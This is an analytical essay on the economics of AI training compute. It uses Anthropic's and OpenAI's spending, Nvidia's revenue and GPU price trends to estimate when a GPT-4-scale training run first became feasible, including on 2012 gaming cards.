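Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went to serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, leaving at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Half-year figures in a prospectus are normally unaudited.

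The S-1 separates computing for paying customers from all other computing, but it doesn't separate training from research, or final training runs from the rest. Anthropic treats its computing as a single pool and does not disclose how it divides the pool. If final runs took the same 10–23% of R&D computing as at the three companies above, they would have cost roughly $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion in those six months. That is a guess based on other companies, and part of the $5.93 billion is for internal use unrelated to R&D.

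Converting even that guess into FLOP would require knowing which chips Anthropic used. Anthropic runs Nvidia and AMD chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and doesn't disclose the proportions. For OpenAI in 2022, one could at least assume that almost everything ran on A100s.

The prospectus also discloses commitments to buy computing, but such commitments don't measure what Anthropic could put into a training run this year. At the end of June 2026, it had promised to buy at least $265.6 billion of computing, about thirty times what it had spent in the previous half-year. It has signed more contracts since. Tom's Hardware adds up the named deals to about $800 billion, and Reuters had earlier reported at least $518 billion over a decade, but Anthropic left its own total blank. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against comparing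 the published totals, because they mix fixed obligations with spending that may never happen.

The best figures for OpenAI are still those in its leaked audited accounts, which show that it paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, including $10.59 billion for R&D and $6.05 billion for cost of revenue. Zitron believes the R&D payments most likely represent the cost of training OpenAI's models, which is true only if "training" includes every experiment. If the 2024 proportions still held, about $1 billion of the R&D payments went to the final training runs of released models.

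### From Nvidia's revenue to a ceiling on one run

Nvidia's revenue provides a different kind of evidence. It can't show what any developer did, but it limits what all of them together could have done. The calculation has three steps:

chips sold = data-centre revenue × share that comes from chips ÷ price per chip

total speed = chips sold × rated speed

largest possible run = total speed × utilisation × seconds

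In 2022, Nvidia's data-centre business brought in roughly $3.5 billion a quarter, or $14 billion for the year. If 80% of that came from chips and each cost $15,000, Nvidia sold about 750,000 A100s. Their combined rated speed was 2.3e20 FLOP/s. Running all of them for 95 days at 35% utilisation would give 6.7e26 FLOP, about thirty times GPT-4's training compute.

Epoch AI makes a more careful version of this estimate by adding up sales over successive years. It starts from a dataset of known AI clusters and multiplies the number of chips of each type by their estimated price. These clusters account for only about 20% of Nvidia's data-centre sales, so Epoch AI assumes that the missing clusters contain the same mixture of chips and scales up the total to match Nvidia's revenue. It allows three months between the sale of a chip and its first use, and it removes old chips as they fail, after five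 years on average.

On this estimate, the world's Nvidia data-centre chips had a combined capacity of about 4e21 FLOP/s by the end of 2024, equivalent to four million H100s. That capacity had grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since 2019. The next table shows the sum of Epoch AI's figures for each generation of chips, and the largest training run that all the chips together could have completed in 95 days at 35% utilisation.

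| End of year | Installed speed | Largest possible 95-day run | Multiple of GPT-4's 2.1e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.6e19 FLOP/s | 7.5e25 FLOP | 4 |
| 2019 | 5.4e19 | 1.6e26 | 7 |
| 2020 | 1.4e20 | 3.9e26 | 19 |
| 2021 | 3.3e20 | 9.5e26 | 45 |
| 2022 | 8.5e20 | 2.4e27 | 120 |
| 2023 | 1.4e21 | 4.1e27 | 190 |
| 2024 | 3.9e21 | 1.1e28 | 530 |

The ceiling is far above the compute any developer used in a training run. GPT-4's 25,000 A100s had a combined rated speed of 7.8e18 FLOP/s, about 1.5% of the stock in the spring of 2022. A global shortage of chips therefore did not prevent a run of the same size a year or two earlier, though a single buyer might have struggled to get enough of them.

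By this estimate, the world's entire stock of Nvidia data-centre chips first matched the speed of GPT-4's cluster in the second quarter of 2018. Before then, nobody could have completed the run in 95 days on those chips. If one company could obtain at most a tenth of the stock, the earliest date moves to the second quarter of 2020. A tenfold change shifts the date by less than three years here, compared with seven years in the fixed-budget calculation, because the stock grows with total spending as well as with price-performance. These dates are approximate because Epoch AI's data are thin before 2019 and include Volta chips a few months before Nvidia began selling them.

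### How far the ceiling could be off

Chip prices may be the largest uncertainty in converting revenue to a number of chips. Nvidia rarely publishes what large customers pay. Epoch AI starts from each chip's list price and lowers it by 30% a year, because A100s and H100s seem to have sold for about half their original price after two years. In Epoch AI's data, the total computing power of the A100's generation of chips grew by 5.2e20 FLOP/s during 2022, equivalent to 1.7 million A100s. The simple calculation above, which assumed $15,000 per chip, gave 750,000. For the same revenue to buy 1.7 million, the average chip would have to cost about $6,700.

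Epoch AI tested price declines of 10% to 40% a year and found totals between 3e21 and 5e21 FLOP/s for its latest date. Its published 90% interval is narrower, from 3.6e21 to 4.7e21, because it comes from repeatedly resampling the clusters and doesn't include errors in the price assumptions. Such errors are tolerable for dating a run, since the stock more than doubles every year and even a factor of two moves the date by only ten months.

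Networking equipment is a smaller problem. Nvidia also sells the cables and switches that connect its chips, a business it expanded by buying Mellanox in a deal announced in 2019. Epoch AI assumes that chips bring in 80% of data-centre revenue and believes the true share has stayed between 70% and 90%. An error of ten percentage points would change the estimated number of chips by about an eighth. The delay between sale and use matters somewhat more, because the stock grows by a factor of 2.3 a year, or about 23% in three months. But Epoch AI got similar results when it assumed delays of one month and six months.

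Epoch AI's count also leaves out Nvidia's gaming cards and every chip that Nvidia didn't make. Epoch AI thinks that Google's TPUs may provide as much total computing power as Nvidia's chips, which would double the ceiling. Leaving out TPUs distorts the estimate even more for some developers. TPUs account for about half of the value of Anthropic's named contracts, so an estimate based on Nvidia's sales would miss much of the computing that Anthropic expects to use.

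All these errors affect the estimate of the world's stock of chips. Estimating how much of that stock a single run could use is much less certain, because the chips belong to many owners in many places. Epoch AI argues that most AI computing probably doesn't go to the leading developers. Those developers also use part of their share to serve customers, as Anthropic's accounts show, and only chips on a fast shared network can easily work on one model. These facts explain how GPT-4 could be the largest known model of its time with 1.5% of the stock.

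Nvidia's latest results don't help with this last step. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, about thirty times the quarterly figure in 2022. Like other quarterly results, these are unaudited. If 80% of that revenue came from chips, and all of them were H100s at $24,000 each, one quarter's sales would add 3.5e21 FLOP/s, almost as much as the whole stock at the end of 2024. Newer chips provide more FLOP/s per dollar, so the true figure is probably higher.

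Nvidia divides this revenue by type of customer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), $60.1 billion came from the largest cloud and internet companies, and $47.5 billion came from smaller cloud providers, industry and other businesses. These categories don't separate training from serving. Nvidia may not know that split itself, since a cloud company can rent a chip to a developer for a training run one month and use the same chip to answer users' questions the next.

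## When a GPT-4-scale run became affordable

One way to estimate when a run of GPT-4's size became feasible is to start from GPT-4's amortised cost of $40 million in the summer of 2022 and work backwards, as the same computing gets more expensive, until the cost reaches a chosen budget. Another is to calculate how long the clusters that existed in 2019, 2020 and 2021 would each have taken. For a budget of $1 billion, the first method gives a date around 2011, years before any known cluster could have finished the run in a reasonable time.

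### How quickly chips got cheaper

GPT-3 and GPT-4 both ran on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for video games. To measure how GPU price-performance improved, Epoch AI merged two lists of prices and specifications. The resulting dataset covered 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch excluded older chips, partly because they could do little besides graphics and partly because it couldn't verify their speeds. It then divided each GPU's speed in 32-bit calculations by its price and fitted an exponential trend.

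On this fit, FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72), or grew 1.33x a year. FLOP per dollar grows at the same rate if the time chips stay in use doesn't change. Among the 26 GPUs in the data that researchers had used for machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years. Epoch AI suspects that this faster growth partly reflects laboratories moving to better chips. For the best-value GPU of each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years.

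Epoch AI has since published other rates. One is that leading AI chips became 30% more cost-effective each year. The current figure in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, is 1.49x a year since 2023 (90% interval 1.36x to 1.66x). Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by buyers' inflation-adjusted spending on them, then fitted a trend to twelve quarters, so chips that sold widely count for more. Cost-effectiveness rose about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The series is also a poor guide to earlier prices because it starts after OpenAI had finished training GPT-4.

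If *g* is the yearly growth in FLOP per dollar, the affordability date for a given budget is

date = mid-2022 − ln(budget ÷ $40 million) ÷ ln *g*

A rate of 1.35x lies between the 1.33x for all GPUs and the 1.38x that Cottier and colleagues use.

| Yearly growth | What it describes | $40 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26x | Best-value GPU of each month, 2006–2021 | 2022 | 2018 | 2008 |
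| 1.30x | Leading AI chips | 2022 | 2019 | 2010 |
| 1.33x | All 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 2022 | 2019 | 2011 |
| **1.35x** | **Middle value** | **2022** | **2019** | **2011** |
| 1.40x | GPUs used for machine learning | 2022 | 2019 | 2012 |
| 1.49x | AI chips sold in 2023–2025 | 2022 | 2020 | 2014 |

The $40 million column is 2022 by construction. The $100 million date is fairly stable because it is only about three years from 2022. A billion dollars is 25 times GPT-4's cost, or 4.6 doublings, so any error in the doubling time is multiplied by 4.6 in the $1 billion date.

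These dates assume somebody already owns the cluster. If its price falls by a factor of 1.35 a year, a buyer with $1 billion could have afforded the whole $800 million cluster from late 2021, but a buyer with $100 million could not afford it until about 2029.

### Checking the trend against real chips and runs

A smooth trend may not fit the particular chips a laboratory could buy. Cottier and colleagues list prices and speeds for four generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips, which allow a more direct calculation. The next table uses their mark-ups for servers and networking, and assumes 35% utilisation and a training run of 2.1e25 FLOP. The amortised costs are for new chips and exclude energy, which would add more for the older generations.

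| Chip | Price | Rated speed (FLOP/s) | Amortised cost of the run | Chips for a 95-day run | Purchase cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80, November 2014 | $5,000 | 8e12 | $770 million | 914,000 | $9.2 billion |
| P100, June 2016 | $5,699 | 1.9e13 | $350 million | 385,000 | $4.2 billion |
| V100, March 2018 | $11,458 | 1.25e14 | $120 million | 58,000 | $1.4 billion |
| A100, May 2020 | $15,000 | 3.12e14 | $60 million | 23,000 | $720 million |

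The A100 figure is higher than $40 million because OpenAI's chips had already lost much of their value by 2022.

From the K80 to the A100, the cost fell almost thirteenfold in five and a half years, or nearly 1.6x a year. The trend of 1.35x a year misses some of this decline because it measures speed with 32-bit numbers, while developers were switching to 16-bit numbers and Nvidia was adding circuits that multiply them very quickly. Epoch AI found that ordinary 16-bit speed rose by 36% a year, with further gains from the special circuits and number formats. Since prices fell faster than the trend, they must have started higher than it implies. On data-centre chips, $1 billion would have covered the amortised cost from about 2014, three years later than the trend suggests. Gaming cards gave more arithmetic for the money, at least on paper.

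The $100 million date is better supported. New V100s could have done the run for $120 million in 2018, and at the usual rate of depreciation the cost would have fallen to $100 million by about the end of the year. But this assumes 35% utilisation, and OpenAI got only about 20% from its V100s when it trained GPT-3. At 20%, the cost would not have fallen to $100 million until autumn 2020.

The cost of actual training runs is another check. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 cost $2 million to train, using 3.1e23 FLOP. At that price, GPT-4's compute would have cost about $135 million in early 2020, compared with $80 million on the trend. The $2 million is rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from $100 million to $170 million. Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia published in October 2021, cost $4 million for 8.6e23 FLOP, which would put GPT-4's compute at $98 million. So $100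 million may not have bought GPT-4's compute until 2020 or 2021, at least for developers who used Nvidia's chips as inefficiently as most did at the time.

Google could have trained a model of GPT-4's scale for less. Its language model PaLM, published in April 2022, took 2.5e24 FLOP and cost an estimated $3 million to train. At the same cost per FLOP, a run like GPT-4's would have cost $25 million. Google trained PaLM on its own TPUs. Cottier and colleagues estimate that these cost about $5,000 each to produce, but nobody outside Google knows the real figure, and their amortised cost estimates for TPUs are uncertain by a factor of five.

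After 2022, the trend's estimates are reasonably close to actual costs. Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B, released in June 2024, with 1.8e25 FLOP for about $20 million. At that price per FLOP, GPT-4's compute would have cost $23 million, and the trend gives $24 million. At the price per FLOP of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, GPT-4's compute would have cost $21 million, a little above the trend's $17 million.

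### Why budgets matter more than chip prices

If the compute threshold or the price is wrong by a factor *k*, the affordability date moves by

ln *k* ÷ ln *g* years

At 1.35x a year, a twofold error moves the date by 2.3 years, a threefold error by 3.7 years, and a tenfold error by 7.7 years.

However, the formula describes a developer whose budget never changes, and the budgets for the largest models have grown enormously. Cottier and colleagues took the 41 models that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out, and found that the amortised cost of training had grown 2.4x a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0x to 2.9x). The compute that such a budget buys grows by the product of the two rates, 2.4 × 1.35 = 3.24x a year. The effect of an error becomes

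ln *k* ÷ ln(*g* × yearly growth of budgets)

Now a tenfold error moves the date by only two years, and a threefold error by eleven months.

The growth rate of budgets is uncertain. Excluding the models that Google trained on TPUs, Cottier and colleagues estimate about 3.0x a year. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* used 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022 and estimated 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.1x. The *Trends in AI* dashboard now gives 3.5x, and at that rate a tenfold error moves the date by about a year and a half. All these rates far exceed the growth in price-performance.

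From 2016 to 2022, a budget growing 2.4x a year would increase about 190-fold, while price-performance improving 1.35x a year would increase sixfold. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending, and considers the use of more chips the most likely main cause since 2018.

If budgets had not grown, a GPT-4-scale run would have come much later. The most expensive run of 2016 in Epoch AI's list is GNMT, Google's translation system, at $200,000. A developer limited to that budget would have to wait until about 2040 for a GPT-4-scale run, and one with GPT-3's budget of $2 million would have to wait until about 2032. The run happened in 2022 because OpenAI was willing to spend twenty times as much as it had on GPT-3 a little over two years before. That is growth of more than 3.5x a year, faster than the average for large models.

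Growing budgets narrow the margin of error by making the date less sensitive to chip prices, but they also make it depend on when companies decide to spend more, and those decisions don't follow a regular pattern. OpenAI could have paid the amortised cost of GPT-4's compute in 2020 if it had found $150 million for a single run. If GPT-3 had disappointed OpenAI's investors, they might have refused the money for years.

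Suppose budgets had followed their trend from GPT-3's $2 million in early 2020. At 2.4x growth a year, they would have reached $15 million by mid-2022 and matched the falling price of a run of GPT-4's size in spring 2023. At 3.0x a year, they would have matched it in late 2022. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, a few months before either date. This test is slightly circular because GPT-4 is one of the 41 models used to estimate the growth rates, though one model has little effect on a regression of that size.

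### What the clusters of 2019 to 2022 could have done

Prices don't tell us whether anyone had enough chips in one place. The obvious candidate is the cluster of 10,000 V100s on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. At 30% utilisation it would have needed

2.1e25 FLOP ÷ (10,000 × 1.25e14 FLOP/s × 0.30) = 5.6e7 seconds, or 21 months

At the 20% utilization that GPT-3 achieved, the run would have taken 32 months. A run started in January 2020 would have finished between October 2021 and the autumn of 2022, so in the worse case OpenAI would have finished no earlier than it actually did.

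*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles data on about 500 large systems that came into operation from 2019 on. The largest in January 2019 was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 27,648 V100s. Google later trained PaLM on 6,144 TPU v4 chips. Cottier and colleagues put the speed of a TPU v4 at 28% of an H100's, or about 2.8e14 FLOP/s.

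| Cluster | In use by | Months at 20% utilisation | At 30% | At 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, 27,648 V100s | January 2019 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| OpenAI, 10,000 V100s | Early 2020 | 32 | 21 | 14 |
| Google, 6,144 TPU v4s | Early 2022 | 23 | 15 | 10 |
| OpenAI, 25,000 A100s | Spring 2022 | 5 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

These times leave out failures and restarts. The 45% column is optimistic for the V100s but less so for Google's chips, which would have needed about ten months at that rate. If Google had started at the beginning of 2022, it would have finished around November, three months after OpenAI. Google's machine was big enough, but the run would have displaced its other work for most of a year. Summit looks like the best candidate before 2020, but it was a public research machine, and its total rated speed doesn't show that scientists could have run one language model across all of it.

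Public evidence doesn't establish when a buyer could first have had tens of thousands of A100s. With the usual allowance for delivery, the first installations would have been in about August 2020. In Pilz and colleagues' data, V100s still made up more than 90% of installed performance between 2019 and 2021. The A100 became prominent in 2021 and was the most common chip by 2023. Their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so it could easily have missed an early cluster. Total supply was probably large enough in 2021, when the stock of Nvidia's data-centre chips grew by the equivalent of some 600,000 A100s, because an order for 25,000 would have been only about 4% of that growth. A date in 2021 therefore seems reasonable, and the end of 2020 is possible for a customer that Nvidia wanted to favour.

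The growth of the largest clusters points to the same year. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading company-owned systems grew 2.7x a year, and that the hardware cost of leading systems in general grew 1.9x a year. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 2.0e20 FLOP/s and hardware worth about $7 billion. It was about 26 times as fast as GPT-4's cluster and cost nearly nine times as much as that cluster's $800 million. Extrapolating back from Colossus at those growth rates suggests that the leading cluster would have matched GPT-4's in speed around the end of 2021 and in cost a month or two earlier. But this estimate relies on a single system, and Colossus may have been above or below the trend for its year.

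### Why nobody would have trained for years

The main reason for OpenAI not to start a 21-month run on 10,000 V100s in 2020 was that a later run on better chips would have caught up. An A100 is about two and a half times as fast as a V100, so 10,000 of them would need eight and a half months at the same utilisation. Suppose one laboratory started on V100s in January 2020. A competitor could wait almost thirteen months, start on A100s in late January 2021, and finish on the same day in October. If it couldn't get the chips in time, it could start in mid-April with 14,000 of them and still finish that day. While waiting, the competitor would have learned more about how to train the model, whereas the first laboratory would have been stuck with its choices from January 2020. The A100s would have cost about 30% more per chip, but they would also have been worth more afterwards.

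Epoch AI's 2022 model of run lengths turns this into a general limit. With a fixed budget, starting *L* years before the deadline gives

FLOP per dollar ∝ *L* × *g*^(−*L*)

The best length for a run is 1 ÷ ln *g*. At Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.46 years, that is 3.55 years, or about 43 months. Delaying the start by one month brings chips that are about 2.4% better value but loses a month of computing, which is also about 2.4% of a 43-month run. The gain and the loss cancel out at that length, so anyone planning a longer run would do better to wait.

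Better software and growing budgets lower the limit. The last column below uses a later, faster estimate of software progress.

| What improves while a developer waits | Limit published in 2022 | Limit with faster software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3.55 years | 3.55 years |
| Chips and software | 1.22 years | 10 months |
| Chips and budgets | 9 months | 9 months |
| Chips, software and budgets | 2.5 months | 5.4 months |

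The published 2.5 months seems to be a mistake. Combining Epoch AI's own growth rates for the three gives about six and a half months, and 5.4 months fits the faster software estimate. A developer who can add new chips during a run can spend new money as it arrives, so a growing budget is no longer a reason to wait, and the limit goes back to between 1.2 and 3.6 years.

A later test compared the model with 95 past runs, out of 746, that had enough information available. The longest, in 2019, took 4,320 hours, or six months, which exceeds the 5.4-month limit but none of the longer ones. The model was less accurate as a description of how people make decisions. On average, researchers used GPUs released two and a half years earlier, which offered about half the price-performance available at the time. Longer runs did not use worse chips than shorter runs from the same year, although the model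 implies a trade-off between run length and chip quality. Researchers who answered questions about this said they don't plan around hardware improvements because they come in large jumps that are hard to predict.

The test therefore casts more doubt on the explanation for the limits than on the limits themselves. GPT-4 fits the same pattern, since its A100s had been on the market for two years when the run began. Developers may keep runs short for simpler reasons, such as competition, impatient managers, or the risk of discovering a mistake after a year. A researcher at Epoch AI later wrote that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the drawbacks of a late release. Although runs have been getting longer by around 30% a year, he still expected a practical maximum of about a year.

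At any utilisation in the table, 10,000 V100s could not have supplied GPT-4's compute within a year. At 30% utilisation, a developer would have needed nearly 18,000 V100s or 7,000 A100s to finish in a year, and about 36,000 V100s or 14,000 A100s to finish in six months, the length of the longest known run.

### Dates for each sense of feasible

A GPT-4-scale run became feasible in about 2019, in the weakest sense that machines existed which could have done it. The supercomputer Summit could have finished it in eight months at 30% utilisation. The run became feasible in 2020 for a company that could gather at most a tenth of Nvidia's installed data-centre chips.

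The date when a giant company could first have paid for the run depends on whether it had to cover only the amortised cost or buy the whole cluster. A billion dollars would have covered the amortised cost starting some time between 2011 and 2014. But no company owned a suitable cluster then, and building one from K80s in late 2014 would have taken over 900,000 chips and about $9 billion. By 2018, a cluster of V100s would have cost about $1.4 billion, which the largest technology companies could have afforded. However, the 58,000 V100s needed would have been more than a quarter of Nvidia's installed data-centre capacity at the end of 2018 and about a seventh a year later, so 2018 is very early for such an order. A range of 2018 to 2020 is more realistic than one based on the amortised cost alone.

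In the strictest sense, a GPT-4-scale run became affordable only when someone would have committed the money. The growth of the largest clusters puts this in late 2021, and the growth of training budgets since GPT-3 puts it between late 2022 and the spring of 2023. OpenAI's run in the summer of 2022 falls between these estimates. A richer or more confident company could have done a run of this scale two or three years earlier with the chips already on sale.

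## GPT-4 on the graphics cards of 2012

In 2012 three researchers spent five to six days training AlexNet, a neural network that recognises objects in photographs, on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, calculated that with unlimited money, a three-month run on the same type of card could have been as large as 1e26 FLOP, about five times GPT-4's training compute. It would have used 16 million cards costing around $5 billion. If they are right, the chips for a GPT-4-scale run were on sale ten years before OpenAI did one.

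### Splitting one model across millions of cards

*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes the calculation behind the simulator. For the GTX 580, it combines three ways of dividing the work.

Data parallelism gives several groups of cards a copy of the model each. Every group processes different text, and after each batch the groups add up their corrections so that the copies stay identical. The number of useful copies is limited, because beyond a certain batch size more text hardly improves the correction.

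Pipeline parallelism gives each group a few consecutive layers of the model. The cards exchange little data, but the later groups have nothing to do until the first results reach them. With *p* stages and *m* portions of text in each batch, a simple schedule leaves the cards idle for this share of the time:

idle share = (*p* − 1) ÷ (*p* − 1 + *m*)

With 32 stages and 32 portions, the cards are idle 49% of the time. With 310 portions, it is only 9%.

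Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications inside a single layer across cards. Each card has only part of each sum, so the cards have to combine their results at every layer, in both the forward and backward pass. This takes so much communication that developers usually keep tensor parallelism within one server. The simulation assumes servers of eight cards, with 8 GB/s of bandwidth per card inside the server and 1 GB/s per card between servers.

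The program searches for the smallest cluster that can finish in the time allowed and the fastest way to divide the work across it. For the 1e26 run, the result was 1,024 copies of the model, each split into 32 pipeline stages with 512 cards sharing each layer, for a total of 16.8 million cards. Because 512 cards fill 64 servers, even the tensor parallelism has to cross between servers.

Utilisation falls as runs grow because the work is split into smaller pieces, which need more data for each operation. Halving the sides of two square matrices cuts the arithmetic needed to multiply them by a factor of eight, but the data by only four. Larger runs also need more steps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the useful batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, while the amount of text grows with its square root. A run a thousand times larger must therefore fit ten times as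 many steps into the same three months. Eventually the cards spend much of their time waiting for data.

Erdil and Besiroglu looked for the largest training run that would keep utilisation above 80% of what a single card can sustain. The limit is about 2e28 FLOP on H100s, 200 times higher than on GTX 580s. One reason the gap isn't larger is that the GTX 580 is slow. At its rated speed, it performs about 6,300 operations in the time it takes to send one 32-bit number to another server. An H100 performs about 20,000 in the time it takes to send a 16-bit number, so it needs a much faster network to stay busy.

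### How much depends on guesses

Most of the card's specifications, including its rated speed of 1.58e12 FLOP/s, come from its data sheet. Erdil and Besiroglu marked the others as speculative: a maximum sustained speed of 85% of the rated speed, a delay of 22.5 microseconds for each matrix multiplication, and a network delay of 5 microseconds.

The 85% looks optimistic. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) measured 1.22e12 FLOP/s for ordinary matrix multiplication on an overclocked GTX 580, or 77% of the standard card's rated speed. Their neural-network code reached 50–64%. Overclocking raises a card's top speed, so the true percentages were slightly lower, though larger matrices might have run faster.

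The delays matter much less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give a formula for the largest run that delays alone would allow at good utilisation:

largest run ≈ (batch size ÷ layers × training time ÷ delay)² ÷ 480

With their usual values of 4 million tokens per batch and 100 layers, a total delay of 27.5 microseconds gives a limit of about 3e29 FLOP. Even if the real delays were ten times as long, the limit would be 3e27 FLOP, well above the simulated run.

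The result is far more sensitive to the speed of the links between servers. If that speed halves, each card needs a block of the model twice as wide to stay busy. The block has four times the area, so only a quarter as many cards can share a given model. A smaller run also uses a smaller model, which can be split among even fewer cards, and in the paper's simplified formula the limit falls sixteenfold. That would bring it to about 6e24 FLOP, below GPT-4's training compute. A GPT-4-scale run would still be possible, but utilisation would be lower, so it would need more cards.

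The assumed 1 GB/s was realistic for the period. Coates and colleagues built a cluster of 16 servers, each with four GTX 680 gaming cards and a 56-gigabit InfiniBand adapter, which provides 1.75 GB/s per card in each direction. They needed InfiniBand because copying 1 GB of parameters over ordinary Ethernet would have taken at least eight seconds, while a card could calculate its corrections in milliseconds per image. But a GPT-4-scale run would have needed more than 400,000 servers, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph mostly ignore network layout.

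### The cost of GPT-4's amount of compute

The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* puts the cost at about ten times that of modern hardware. It seems to compare the $5 billion for the old cards with the $400 million that Erdil and Besiroglu give for the A100s in GPT-4's cluster. But the $5 billion is for a run of 1e26 FLOP, almost five times GPT-4's training compute. The A100s for a run that size would cost about $1.9 billion, so the old cards are about two and a half times as expensive for the same work. The mistake is easy to make because Erdil and Besiroglu describe their result as enough for "a model as big as GPT-4" and then give the price of the larger run.

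Scaling the simulated cluster of 16.8 million cards down to GPT-4's 2.1e25 FLOP gives about 3.4 million cards, or $1 billion. This is somewhat more cards than the run should need. At their full rated speed, 16.8 million cards would perform 2.1e26 FLOP in three months, and the simulated run uses only 48% of that. Utilisation should be at least 68%, which is 80% of the sustainable 85%. It is lower probably because the program considers only cluster sizes that divide evenly, and the next size down may have been too small.

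| Utilisation | Cards for 2.1e25 FLOP in three months | Cost at $300 each | Power for the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68%, the simulation's minimum | 2.5 million | $0.7 billion | 0.6 GW |
| 50%, close to the simulated cluster | 3.4 million | $1.0 billion | 0.8 GW |
| 35%, as assumed for GPT-4 | 4.8 million | $1.4 billion | 1.2 GW |
| 20%, as for GPT-3 | 8.5 million | $2.5 billion | 2.1 GW |

The price of $300 may also be too low. TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 580* gives a launch price of $499 in November 2010 for the standard 1.5 GB card. The review site Hardware Canucks found the 3 GB version, which the simulation uses, selling for $540 to $605. At $540 each, 3.4 million cards would have cost $1.8 billion, though a buyer of millions of ageing cards could have expected a large discount.

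### What the price of the cards leaves out

The cards would also have needed servers and a network. The Register (2013) repeats a figure of about $20,000 for the hardware that Coates and colleagues used. This is probably for their three-server version, since the 64 cards in the full cluster would alone have cost more than that. If the twelve cards in three servers cost $500 each, everything else came to about $1,170 per card. For 3.4 million cards, that adds $4 billion, or $2 billion if eight cards share the equipment that served four. With cards at $300, the whole cluster would have cost $3 billion to $5 billion, roughly four to six times the $800 million estimated for GPT-4's cluster.

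Getting enough electricity would have been harder than paying for it. TechPowerUp and TechSpot both list a maximum draw of 244 watts per card, so 3.4 million cards would have drawn 0.83 GW. Processors, networking and cooling would probably have pushed the total above 1 GW. Over three months, the cards alone would have used 1.8 billion kilowatt-hours, costing about $90 million at five cents per kilowatt-hour. By a rough rule of thumb of $10 million per megawatt, a data centre to house the cards would have cost over $8 billion, more than everything inside it.

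Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that cards never fail, and consider failures in clusters of a million or more "nontrivial but likely manageable". If a card lasts five years on average, a cluster of 3.4 million loses one every 46 seconds, so stopping the whole run each time would be impractical. In the simulated layout, however, each copy of the model occupies 32 × 512 = 16,384 cards and would lose one only every two or three hours. Engineers could drop the affected copy, replace the card and reload the parameters from another copy. Gaming cards of that generation also lacked error-correcting memory, so some errors would have gone unnoticed.

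Memory is less of an obstacle than 3 GB per card suggests. Training in 32-bit numbers takes about 16 bytes per parameter, for the parameter itself, its correction and two running averages. GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion parameters would need 29 TB, and 16,384 cards have 49 TB in total. The remaining 20 TB would have to hold the intermediate results. The standard 1.5 GB cards would have only 25 TB in total, so the same layout wouldn't work without also dividing the running averages among the copies.

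That makes the supply of 3 GB cards important, and Fudzilla notes that they were variants from Nvidia's partners. Nvidia does not report sales by model, but its revenue gives a sense of scale. For the financial year that ended in January 2013, NVIDIA (2013) reported revenue of $4.28 billion, less than the price of the 16 million cards in the simulation. Engadget's *NVIDIA posts Q4 2013 earnings* (2013) puts the GPU division's share at $3.2 billion. An order worth $1 billion would be nearly a third of that, or somewhat less after card makers and shops take their cut. Nvidia could not have filled such an order from stock, but it could perhaps have done so over a year or two by giving up other products.

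### Why gaming cards are so much cheaper

Data-centre chips cost more than gaming cards mainly because they move data faster and can store more. For example, the RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, does arithmetic about as fast as the A100, a data-centre chip.

| | RTX 4090 | A100 | A100 ÷ RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $1,599 | $15,000 | 9.4 |
| 8-bit operations per second | 6.6e14 | 6.2e14 | 0.9 |
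| Memory | 24 GB | 80 GB | 3.3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.08 TB/s | 2.04 TB/s | 1.9 |
| Speed of links to other chips | 64 GB/s | 600 GB/s | 9.4 |

A game usually runs on one card, so players have little use for fast links, while a developer who trains a large model needs them. The ratios for price and link speed match only by coincidence in this one pair. Some of the price gap is probably profit, because Nvidia has had few serious competitors in data centres and its customers there can pay far more than households.

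The price gap between consumer and data-centre chips makes any single series of chip prices hard to interpret. At $300, the GTX 580 cost $190 per 1e12 FLOP/s, while the K80 data-centre chip of 2014 cost $625 per 1e12 FLOP/s. In a series that included both, computation would appear to have become about three times as expensive.

| Chips compared | Price of 1e12 FLOP/s | Yearly growth in FLOP/s per dollar |
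|---|---|---|
| K80 (2014) and A100 (2020) | $625 and $48 | 1.6x |
| GTX 580 (2012) and A100 (2020) | $190 and $48 | 1.2x |
| GTX 580 (2012) and RTX 4090 (2022) | $190 and $2.42 | 1.5x |

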